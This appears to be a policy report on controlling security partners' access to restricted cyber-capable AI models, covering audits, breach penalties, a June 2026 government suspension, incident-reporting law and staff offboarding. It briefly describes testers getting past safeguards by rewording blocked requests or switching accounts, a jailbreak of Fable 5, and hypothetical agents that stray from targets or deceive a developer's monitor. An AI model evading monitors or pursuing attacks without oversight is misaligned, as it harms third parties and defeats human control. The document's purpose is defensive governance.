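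The auditor should check the sign-in log against the list of approved users, and the list against the log. An account in the log but not on the list may belong to an intruder or to a colleague added in a hurry. A person on the list who never signs in may be using someone else's account. Anthropic requires everyone a partner adds to meet the tier's security requirements, so the auditor should pick a few recent additions and ask for their background checks. OpenAI tells customers to name the person who runs their first workflow and the person who reviews it, so an auditor can start with those two people.

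For the session check, the auditor should draw the sample from the developer's log, because a partner that supplied the list could leave out sessions it wanted to hide. Suppose the auditor picks a session from 14 October in which the model wrote an exploit for a client's payment page. Harrow Lane has to produce the transcript and a permission letter, and the auditor checks that the letter names the page, covers that date and came from someone entitled to give permission. Under zero data retention the developer has no transcript, so the auditor has to read the partner's copy on the partner's premises.

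By the time of an annual audit, the developer will normally have deleted all but the last month's prompts. To keep a sample for the audit, the developer could pick a few session numbers at random each month and tell the partner to preserve the transcripts and permissions from those sessions. The partner can't behave differently in the chosen sessions because it learns which they are only after the work is over.

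The auditor should also pick some permission letters and look for the matching sessions. If Harrow Lane had permission for a two-week test in June but its account shows no activity during those two weeks, the testers may have used another tool or an account the developer does not know about.

Random sampling can find common failures but is likely to miss rare ones. If 2% of a partner's sessions lack authorisation, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 149 raises that to 95%. If only one session in 100,000 is misuse, no sample of practical size will reliably find it. The developer has to rely on monitoring to catch rare misuse, and can use audits to check whether the partner's routine procedures work.

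To test removal of access, the auditor compares the departure dates of the last five people who left the approved team with the times their accounts closed. The partner then removes a test user while the auditor keeps sending harmless requests from that user's account. Changes to access can take several minutes to apply, so a request that succeeds after five minutes doesn't count as a failure, but one that succeeds the next morning does.

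The auditor, not the partner's security lead, should choose whom to interview. Anderson told The Payments Association that banks often outsource critical security work and do not always know their own systems well, so the person who signed the attestation may be repeating what a supplier said. Asking a tester to show the permission for their last test is better than asking whether they always get permission, because the tester has to find the document.

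Each written finding should distinguish missing evidence from evidence of a breach. If a firm could not produce a letter for 3 of 40 sessions, the auditor should write that, rather than claim that the firm attacked three targets without permission, which may be false. The partner should have a few days to correct mistakes in the report before it becomes final.

Checking a repair means testing the control again on later records, because a new policy document doesn't show that the control works. Swift's rule on old evidence is also worth copying. Swift's *Perform an Independent Assessment* lets an assessor rely on the previous year's work only once, and only if neither the user's systems nor the mandatory controls have changed significantly. For a restricted model, a partner's move to a higher tier or approval for client work should also trigger a new audit.

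### Sixty partners and ten audits

Suppose a programme has 60 partners, six of them are breaking the rules, and the developer can afford ten audits a year. If it draws the ten at random, it misses all six offenders only when every one of them falls among the 50 partners it did not pick:

chance of missing all six = (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.32

The developer has about a 68% chance of auditing at least one offender. But any given partner has only a one-in-six chance of being audited each year, so one that keeps breaking the rules has a 58% chance of avoiding an audit for three years in a row.

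These figures assume that auditing an offender always exposes it. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of catching at least one offender falls to 59%, and the chance of catching a given offender falls to 13%. Even if audits never missed an offender and all ten found nothing, as many as 14 of the 60 partners could still be offenders at the usual 95% confidence level.

Suppose the developer scores partners for risk. It might give points for a high access tier, client work, zero data retention, many linked accounts, late responses to flags and a recent change of owner. Fifteen partners score high. The developer audits seven of them, plus three chosen at random from the other 45.

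| How the developer picks ten | Offenders in the high-risk group | Chance of auditing at least one | Average number audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by lot | Makes no difference | 68% | 1.0 |
| Seven high-risk, three others | 4 of 6 | 96% | 2.0 |
| Seven high-risk, three others | 1 of 6 | 63% | 0.8 |
| Ten high-risk, no others | 4 of 6 | 99.6% | 2.7 |

A good score doubles the number of offenders that the developer audits, and in this example a bad score does fairly little harm. However, scoring makes audits less fair and more predictable. A high-risk partner now has a 47% chance of an audit each year, whether or not it is honest, while an offender that looks respectable has only a 7% chance.

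Auditing only high-risk partners gives the best result in the table, but the other 45 would soon realise that they would not be audited. The developer would also never discover if its risk score was wrong. The three randomly chosen audit places keep every partner at some risk of an audit and, over several years, show what the score misses. The developer could have an outsider run the draw and keep the record to prevent accusations that it picked on a competitor.

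### Who can be independent

Swift lets a bank's own staff do the assessment if they are independent of the security team that runs the controls. Each Swift user has to name the department or firm responsible for the assessment. An internal assessment could work for the bank in the restricted-model programme, whose internal auditors do not report to the head of its red team. Harrow Lane has four people and no internal audit department, so it needs an outside assessor.

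A suitable outside auditor may be hard to find. To judge whether an exploit stayed within its permitted scope, an auditor has to understand offensive security, and the firms that do are likely to be partners already or to want to be. Such a firm might be auditing a competitor. It might also hesitate to report that the developer had admitted a partner carelessly if the developer could withdraw the firm's access. An audit firm should therefore disclose any access it holds, and a firm in the programme should not audit the developer.

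Auditors also have a financial incentive to be lenient if partners choose and pay them, because a reputation for leniency will bring them more work. Paying auditors from a common fund and rotating them, as proposed for independent flag reviewers, would help. The developer could also check audit quality by having a second auditor repeat a few audits each year without seeing the first results, similar to Swift's surprise assessments.

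### Who audits the developer

The developer decides whom to admit, whose flags to pursue and whom to suspend, but it earns money from partners and may compete with some of them. An auditor should sample accepted and rejected applications to check whether similar applicants got similar answers. The auditor should also compare how the developer treated a large customer and a small firm that committed the same breach. The audit should also cover the developer's own suppliers, given how outsiders apparently reached Mythos Preview in April.

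A group of central banks, led by the National Bank of Belgium, oversees Swift. The group reviews Swift's external security audits each year and can visit its sites. In 2023 the overseers spent a week examining how Swift managed its suppliers, interviewed staff and gave Swift a list of improvements. But the arrangement is based on memorandums of understanding, and in 2024 the overseers were seeking a law to support it. Swift states that the oversight gives it no certification or approval. No comparable group oversees AI developers' access programmes.

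Illinois has come closest to requiring an outside check. In July 2026 it became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

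Under the Act, the auditor must have experience with people who know frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read them on site. Partners could reasonably ask for the same protections when an auditor visits them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still selects and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to win repeat business.

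The Act does not explicitly mention partner access. The auditor checks the developer's safety framework, a published document on how it manages "catastrophic risk". That term covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a third party's server would fall outside the definition if a tester directed the model through it step by step, however serious the breach of contract. If the tester instead gave the model a target and left it alone for 15 hours, the attack might be covered, provided the damage were great enough.

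Some of the Act's duties come closer to covering partners. Supplying a model to partners for security work appears to count as deploying it, so the developer must publish a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on use. The auditor can check that the report exists, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether partners obey the restrictions. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry out the framework, but that wording fits a vendor that evaluates models better than it fits a partner.

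Other proposals are less advanced. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law orders a study of a similar scheme (DLA Piper, 2026).

The Illinois audit would most clearly cover partner access if a developer's own framework relied on controlling it, for example by listing partner vetting as a safeguard against autonomous cyberattacks. The auditor would then have to check that the developer had vetted its partners. But developers have a reason to leave promises about partners out of their frameworks, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

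## Acting on a breach

Suppose a flag shows that a Harrow Lane tester has pointed the model at a payment page that the client's permission letter doesn't mention, and the session is still running. The developer has to act within minutes on very little information, then reach a decision it can defend if the firm challenges it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the steps its staff follow between a flag and a decision about a partner, so the procedure below is a proposal.

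### From flag to decision

| Step | Who holds the power | Time limit for a severe flag |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Analyst on duty | 15 minutes |
| Contain the account | Analyst on duty for the first 24 hours, then a senior manager | 30 minutes |
| Hear the partner | Investigator | First answer in four hours, full reply in three working days |
| Separate error from intent | Investigator, with a specialist in offensive security | Five working days after the full reply |
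| Decide | Three people who did not investigate, none of them from sales | Two working days after the investigator reports |
| Notify | Legal officer | Owner of the attacked system within 24 hours; authorities by the legal deadline |
| Repair | The partner, with an auditor to test the result | A date set in the decision |
| Restore or remove | The same three people | Two working days after the test |

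The analyst needs to be able to pause an account without approval, because an attack could continue while they wait for it. This power should be limited to one account for one day. Only a senior manager should be able to pause a whole partner's access, so one should be on call at night.

Software can copy the developer's own records in seconds, so preserving them doesn't have to delay the pause. If the partner holds the only readable text, the developer has to ask the partner to preserve it. The request should go to the partner's security lead rather than the tester, who might delete the evidence.

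The developer should tell the partner which session it is asking about and which rule the session seems to have broken, but not exactly what triggered the monitor, because a dishonest user could use that detail to evade the monitor. The developer should notify the owner of the payment page before reaching a verdict, even though notification comes sixth in the table, because an intruder may still be inside the system.

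The investigator then has to test whether the tester misread the letter, the tester ignored it, or the model strayed by itself, for instance by following a link from an approved page to another company's server. The record of the model's tool actions should help to show whether the model strayed by itself. What the tester did afterwards is often the best evidence of whether they misread the letter or ignored it. Under Anthropic's Usage Policy, running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. But a tester who rewords a blocked request 40 times, or carries on from a colleague's account after a pause, is unlikely to have misread the letter. The policy separately forbids using another account to get round a ban.

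The developer should require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. Reasonable suspicion is enough for a one-day pause. The panel should take away a tier only if it thinks a breach is more likely than not, and should remove a partner for dishonesty only if it has clear evidence that the partner was dishonest.

### Penalties from a warning to removal

| Measure | When it fits | How it ends |
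|---|---|---|
| Warning | A harmless first slip | Lapses after a year |
| Correction deadline | A missing control, such as a shared login, with no sign of misuse | The control passes a test |
| Loss of a user | One person misused the model and the firm helped to establish it | Only on appeal |
| Loss of a workspace | One team repeatedly worked without permission letters | An audit of that team |
| Loss of a tier | The firm can't supervise exploit work but its defensive work is sound | A new application after six months |
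| Suspension | Serious harm is possible and the facts are unclear | A review on a fixed date |
| Removal | Managers took part, lied or hid evidence | A new application after two years, if at all |
| Referral to authorities | Evidence of a serious crime, or danger to life | The authorities decide |

Suspension is a precaution, and the developer should describe it that way to the partner and anyone else who asks. The developer can refer a breach to the authorities alongside any other measure. In its Usage Policy, Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but the section on computer systems contains no similar promise about intrusions.

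If Harrow Lane's tester misread an ambiguous letter and stopped when the security lead called, a warning and a clearer letter template would be enough. If the tester switched to a colleague's account after the pause, he should lose his access. The firm should lose its tier only if its managers knew or its supervision plainly failed.

### Fixed penalties or discretion

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its verification programme "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme page doesn't describe an appeal process or explain whether a removed partner may reapply.

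Fixed penalties would make it harder to excuse a large customer for the same kind of breach that led a small firm to lose its access. They would also let a security lead know in advance that reporting a slip brings only a warning, which the lead would have to guess if penalties were entirely discretionary.

But a fixed penalty can't be adjusted for cases that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic's seat cap, with its automatic loss of access, already has this weakness. A dishonest firm could also decide that a breach is worth the known penalty. If the penalty for unapproved client work is a one-month suspension, a firm with a lucrative contract may accept it.

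A developer could publish a range of penalties for each kind of breach, list the facts that would raise or lower the penalty, and require the panel to explain in writing any penalty outside the range. The developer would keep full discretion over containment, where speed matters most and mistakes are easiest to undo. A partner could appeal within ten working days to someone outside the developer, who would rule within another five. A mistaken one-day pause would then do little harm, and a mistaken removal would last about three weeks.

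Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes something similar for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The score would determine how quickly developers respond. The scoring would need to change before it could be used to grade a partner's conduct, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same loss whether or not a weaker model could have written the exploit. The partner's honesty and the harm to others should count for more.

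### What Microsoft proved, and what it only suspected

Microsoft has run into these problems in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security firms details of software flaws before the public gets them, so that the firms can prepare protections for their customers. In 2025 the 17-year-old programme had about 100 partners and could give them up to five days' notice, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

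In March 2012, two days after releasing a fix for a Windows flaw, Microsoft learned of public code that could use the flaw to disable a machine. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that details of the code appeared to match information the company had sent to MAPP partners. In May, Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it.

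Microsoft never showed outsiders the evidence. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reported that the company would not explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done. In the meantime, the researcher Luigi Auriemma and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys details of flaws, both had to deny being the source. A short public finding warns other partners and also protects people who were not at fault.

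Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. The timing raised suspicion of a leak from MAPP, because members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attackers began exploiting SharePoint servers as early as 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so MAPP wasn't the only possible source.

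Microsoft investigated but did not announce that any member had leaked. Its spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company nevertheless stopped sending sample exploit code to members in countries, including China, that require firms to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description, and only when the fix comes out. Microsoft's partner list still includes Alibaba and Baidu.

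In 2012 Microsoft punished one firm for a breach it said it had established, while in 2025 it reduced access for a whole group of firms because of the law they are subject to. The later measure was a reasonable precaution and milder than expelling them all, but it also affected firms that may have done nothing wrong and had no accusation to answer. Red Hot Cyber reports that Qihoo 360 also lost its place in MAPP, in its case after the US government put it on a trade blacklist.

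An AI developer has better evidence than Microsoft had, because every request to a restricted model carries a credential, while a leaked copy of a notice sent to 100 firms may not show who leaked it. The developer should therefore be able to identify an account far more often, and has less excuse for restricting a whole group on suspicion.

### The June 2026 suspension

Even a developer that follows a careful procedure may not control the outcome. Soon after Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June 2026, the White House asked it to remove one of the new partners, and Anthropic did. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* repeats a Wired report that the partner was South Korea's largest mobile operator and that officials were worried about its ties to China. SK Telecom denies having any. It had seven employees in China, and officials were apparently concerned about its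 parent group's larger interests there. Nobody has published evidence that SK Telecom misused the model.

The dispute over Fable 5 began days later, when researchers at Amazon, a partner, tested the public model, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on an 11 June call about another subject. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

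On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at the company, officials then called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A formal letter later that afternoon barred foreign nationals from access, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and by about 10 pm the company had cut off access for everyone.

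Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the only evidence offered was verbal. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a legal process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

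Anthropic's later tests support its view of the technical risk. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. But the government could not have known that at the time from Anthropic's assurances, which is a good reason to have an outsider ready to check.

Access returned in stages. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first partners to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter as referring to "certain trusted partners". Partners abroad had to wait, however well Anthropic had vetted them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

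#### What two weeks cost defenders

Some defensive work continued after the order. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some partners, including the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that it was no longer invited to Glasswing. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access.

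Glasswing's first partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by late May, or roughly 1,400 a week. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that Cloudflare alone found 400 of high or critical severity. At the partners' overall rate, stopping all such work from 12 to 26 June would have delayed the discovery of about 2,900 serious flaws, by a crude estimate. The real number was probably lower, because some partners kept the older model. Flaws were also already being found faster than they were patched, so a delay in finding one may not have delayed its repair.

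To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some disruption continued after the order ended.

A partner can prepare for an emergency by keeping a tested second model ready. The developer can record each partner's country and ownership in its register, so that an order about one group doesn't have to cut off the rest. Checking individual users' nationality is intrusive and harder to do, and it may still miss software that sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned customers that such software could also breach the controls if foreign staff used it indirectly.

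The contract should state that a government order can override the developer's decision and any appeal. It can still require the developer to tell the partner, where the law allows, that the order caused the cut-off. Without that notice, SK Telecom's customers might reasonably assume that Anthropic had caught the company doing something wrong.

### When the partner is also an investor

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with cloud services and belonged to Glasswing when its researchers tested Fable 5. These ties did not lead to silence. But if Amazon's red team had misused Mythos, Anthropic would have had to consider suspending a company that hosts its models and sells them to customers, and some of the evidence might have been on Amazon's servers.

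Other partners besides Amazon also have more than one role. Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds and also develop competing models. Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmakers SK hynix and Samsung, which had joined Anthropic's funding round as strategic investors, received Mythos access in the June expansion. A developer might be too lenient with a supplier it needs or too harsh with a competitor, and even a fair decision about either would look suspicious.

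The simplest remedy is to keep sales and investor-relations staff out of the decision. The investigator can also replace the partner's name with a number before the file reaches the panel, though the panel may easily recognise a file about a cloud provider. An outside reviewer should confirm any decision, including a decision to do nothing, about a partner that is an investor, a cloud provider or one of the developer's ten largest customers.

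In June, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security specialist, for an outside view of Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her experience makes her opinion useful, but Anthropic chose her after the argument had started, and the government had never agreed to accept her judgement. A reviewer's judgement would carry more weight if the developer and its partners had agreed on the reviewer in advance.

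Published figures would let outsiders look for favouritism, but neither company appears to publish how many partners it has warned, suspended or removed. For example, a developer might report 40 confirmed breaches over two years, half by large customers and half by small ones, and say that it suspended two of the large customers and nine of the small ones. Outsiders could then ask whether it was more lenient with large customers.

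| | Suspended | Not suspended | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Small customers | 9 | 11 | 45% |

If size made no difference, a split at least this favourable to large customers would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The developer would need to explain the difference, which could arise without bias if small firms had committed worse breaches. It should therefore publish the severity of the breaches alongside the totals. With only three or four cases a year, readers could guess which partners were involved, so the developer may need to combine figures from several years.

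### Whether the law requires a report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 is already in force and gives developers 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report to the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

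Most misuse by a partner would fall outside SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the first more narrowly, as unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Partners never hold the weights, so most of their misuse would not meet this definition. Catastrophic risk has much the same meaning as in the Illinois Act, including the $1 billion threshold and the exclusion of cyberattacks that a human meaningfully oversees.

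The table applies these definitions to five hypothetical cases. The answers are an interpretation of the statute, which no court appears to have applied to facts like these.

| Case | Report under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tester directs the model, step by step, against a stranger's server | No | Nobody reached the weights, and the harm is far below the threshold |
| A thief uses a partner's key to write malware | Usually no | The thief used the model without reaching its weights |
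| An unattended agent strays from its target and disables a hospital system, and a patient is injured | Probably | The tester had lost control of the model, and somebody was hurt |
| An unattended agent attacks a payment network and causes $1.2 billion in damage | Probably | The damage passes $1 billion and no human supervised the attack |
| An agent deceives the developer's monitor so that it can continue a banned task | Possibly | Evading safeguards can count without any injury, if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe |

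On what is publicly known, the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April belong in the second row.

The answers should be similar in New York, because a March 2026 amendment brought the RAISE Act closer to the Californian law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so the owner of a hacked server could not sue the developer under it for failing to report. In both states the developer must report, but it may depend on the partner for the facts. The legal officer should therefore record within the first day whether an incident might qualify, and revisit the answer as the partner replies.

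Anthropic has promised the US government more than either statute requires. When it announced the return of Fable 5, it committed to quickly investigating significant jailbreaks or "misuse patterns" and notifying the appropriate officials. It set no numerical threshold for "significant", so it might report a breach to a federal agency even if the breach is far too small for SB 53. Foreign partners in particular would want to know this before applying for access, and the developer should state it in the contract.

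## Handling staff who leave with access or knowledge

Most people who stop using a restricted model have done nothing wrong. They resign, finish a contract or move to another team, so no flag or investigation prompts anyone to close their access. If a tester named Priya leaves Harrow Lane for a competitor, the firm can close her account and collect her laptop, but she will still know about an unfixed flaw she found in widely used payment software.

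### What a partner can take back

The table ranks what departing staff might keep by how much harm it could do. The order is a judgement, and the facts of a case could change it.

| Rank | What the leaver has | Can the partner take it back? | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details of unpatched flaws, above all with a working exploit | The files, yes; the knowledge, no | When most users have installed a fix, which may take days or many months |
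| 2 | A working account, key or token | Yes | As soon as someone closes or revokes it |
| 3 | Laptops, saved transcripts and test reports | Mostly, though copies may survive | As maintainers fix the flaws they describe |
| 4 | Knowledge of how access works, such as model names, addresses and who approves new users | No | When somebody changes those details |
| 5 | Prompts and tools that get good results | The files, yes; the ideas, no | Often with the next model |
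| 6 | Working methods and general skill | No | Over years |

Unpatched flaws come first because someone can exploit them without using the model, while requests from an account Priya kept would still pass through the monitors. A forgotten high-tier account could become the top priority if it stayed open for months, since its owner could keep finding new flaws.

Knowledge of how access works can help outsiders get in. Those who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly combined a contractor's credentials with leaked clues about where to find the model.

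### Why the developer may never hear of a departure

When an employee of a partner organisation gives notice, nobody has to tell the developer. The developer can't reliably detect the departure from account activity, because an employee whose account goes quiet could be on holiday, and continued use looks normal.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), its published terms for suppliers, requires a contractor to report a change of ownership within 30 days and to end a worker's access promptly once the worker no longer needs it. But it has a gap, because it does not require the contractor to tell Anthropic when a worker leaves.

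The seat caps on Anthropic's higher tiers give partners a small reason to remove staff who leave, because anyone still on the list takes up a seat the partner may want for someone else. Defense Access has no default cap, so an analyst who has left can stay on the list without taking a seat that someone else needs.

The most reliable remedy is to connect the partner's staff directory to the developer's accounts. When the personnel department marks an employee as gone, the directory sends an instruction to close that person's account. Many services support this through a standard called SCIM. OpenAI's help page for administrators, *Mengurus tenant anda dalam Konsol Pentadbir*, shows where gaps can remain. The partner's identity system manages user records labelled "SCIM", but those labelled "Manual" were created or invited by hand. Customers also manage API members separately from ChatGPT members,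 so a tester who is removed from ChatGPT might still have API access.

Harrow Lane is too small to need a staff directory, so the developer could send its security lead a list of users to reconfirm every month. Anyone the lead did not confirm within five working days would lose access. This has to happen even if the lead never replies, because the lead may be the person who has left.

Searching for inactive accounts is a poor substitute for removing access when staff leave, because it misses former employees who keep signing in. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on supervisors to request removals, with a script that searched for inactive accounts as a backup, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023).

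Individual members have no employer to tell the developer when their work changes. If the volunteer maintainer hands her compression library to someone else, she keeps the Defense Access she received for looking after it. The developer could ask individuals once a year whether they still do the work they described when they applied.

### A programme with 288 leavers a year

Take a programme with 60 partners and 40 users at each, or 2,400 people. If 12% leave their jobs each year, the programme has 288 leavers. If partners take three days on average to remove them:

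former users with access on a given day = 288 ÷ 365 × 3 ≈ 2.4

If people leave independently of one another and at a steady rate, at least one former user would still have access on about 91% of days. The number of former users with access rises in proportion to the delay in removing it.

| How partners remove leavers | Average delay | Former users with access on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory closes the account within an hour | 1 hour | 0.03 |
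| Administrators act on requests | 3 days | 2.4 |
| Monthly reconfirmation only | 15 days | 12 |
| Quarterly reconfirmation only | 46 days | 36 |

The developer should ask partners for their longest delay in removing access as well as their average, because the same average can result from very different delays. Partners might remove everyone after exactly three days, or they might remove 95% at once and overlook the other 5% for 60 days. Both average three days, but in the second case about 14 people a year keep their access for two months.

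The example also leaves out people who change teams, and it assumes that people leave at a steady rate, though departures can come in waves. About 22,000 employees left the US tax agency, the IRS, between April and July 2025, MeriTalk (2026) reported, and in April 2026 the agency still could not find 594 of the more than 32,000 devices and other items it had assigned to them.

### What auditors have found

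Companies that sell identity software publish many of the figures on orphaned accounts, which still work after their owners have left. Several US inspectors general, who audit government agencies and have no such product to sell, have tested for these accounts directly.

An account on a restricted model is most like an account on another outside service. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 people who had left the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency was late in closing 5 of their 13 accounts with Westlaw, a legal database, and 1 of their 3 accounts with a court-records service. The delays ranged from 8 to 59 days. The auditors picked the 20 people by judgement rather than at random, so the rates may not hold for the whole agency. The auditors found no security incident that resulted from these weaknesses.

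Audits within the Department of Homeland Security found failures on a larger scale. Nextgov reported that 159 of 190 people who left ICE still had access after their last day, 25 of them for at least 45 days. At Citizenship and Immigration Services, the figure was 98 of 297 in a statistical sample, according to HSToday. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023) found that 75% of the leavers' accounts it examined were still active after the last workday. Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (2026) reported that Customs and Border Protection had not promptly disabled 20% of the employee accounts that auditors sampled.

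These percentages are not directly comparable, because some audits count an account left open overnight as a failure. ICE's 25 long-lived accounts are more worrying than its 159. If partners in the invented programme did as badly, about 38 of the 288 leavers would keep access for at least 45 days. Those people alone would raise the average delay to almost six days, twice the figure in the example. Private companies with security teams may do better than large government agencies.

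Contractors are harder to track because they may not appear in the personnel system. According to The Washington Times (2024), the IRS listed 18,454 active contractor staff in April 2023, but 10% of them should already have been marked as gone. Thirteen former contractor staff still had network access. In nearly 300 cases, investigators could not work out what access remained because the agency could not find the person's identification number.

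### An offboarding procedure

The partner's security lead should run the proposed procedure below from start to finish. The Federal Trade Commission divided this work among several offices with nobody in charge, and all 20 cases its auditors reviewed were still open with at least one task unfinished.

| Step | Employee leaves | Contractor leaves | Person changes team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Manager tells the personnel department, which tells the security lead the same day | The manager who hired the contractor tells the security lead; the account also has an end date | The old manager tells the security lead before the move |
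| Revoke | Company login, open sessions, personal keys and model access on every route | The same, plus any guest accounts | Membership of the restricted workspace or role |
| Rotate | Shared secrets the person could have copied, and credentials for software they ran | The same | The same |
| Recover | Laptop, security key, transcripts and findings | The same, with written confirmation that the contractor's firm has deleted its copies | Findings that the new job does not require |
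| Tell the developer | Name and time of removal, within one working day | The same | The same |
| Check | Next day: the old account fails and the request log is empty | The same, and again when the firm's contract ends | Next day: the person can sign in to the company but not reach the restricted model |

For a planned departure, access should end after the person's last shift on the project, which may be weeks before their last day of employment. If someone is dismissed, the administrator should close their account while the manager is telling them.

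People who change teams are easy to miss because they still work for the company. If a bank moves a red-team member into product marketing, that person can still get in through single sign-on until someone removes them from the restricted group. Customs and Border Protection failed to review and remove access when people left or changed roles, and blamed human error and difficulty in tracking account changes over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* (2026).

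Software can also keep its access after the person who set it up leaves. If Priya built Harrow Lane's nightly scan, closing her account does not change the scan's credentials. Short-lived tokens leave less for her to copy, but they may be issued to any code run from a repository she can still edit. The firm should remove her from the repository and give the scan a new owner.

The security lead should also ask for a list of unfinished findings. If a serious flaw is recorded only in Priya's notes, the maintainer who could fix it may never learn of it. The handover is the last easy chance to report it.

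A completed ticket does not show that anyone did the work. At the Federal Trade Commission, staff closed 10 of 12 tasks for returning office keys before the keys came back, because open tasks were distorting the agency's headcount. To show that a departed employee's access has ended, the partner should save a record of a failed sign-in to that person's account and a log showing no requests from it since access was removed.

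### When departing thieves take material

Closing an account does not reveal what its owner copied beforehand. The best-known research on what departing staff take comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that collects court cases about insiders. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) drew on 48 cases and found that well over half of the thieves had taken at least some material within 30 days of leaving.

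A year later, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, measured the timing more closely. CERT's database then held 93 cases of this kind. In 45 of them, the person had not stolen first, left next and been discovered last, or the file did not record the order. Another 22 lacked exact dates, which left 26. Moore and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of days between each person's last theft and departure:

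share of last thefts within *d* days of departure ≈ 1 − 0.9795^*d*

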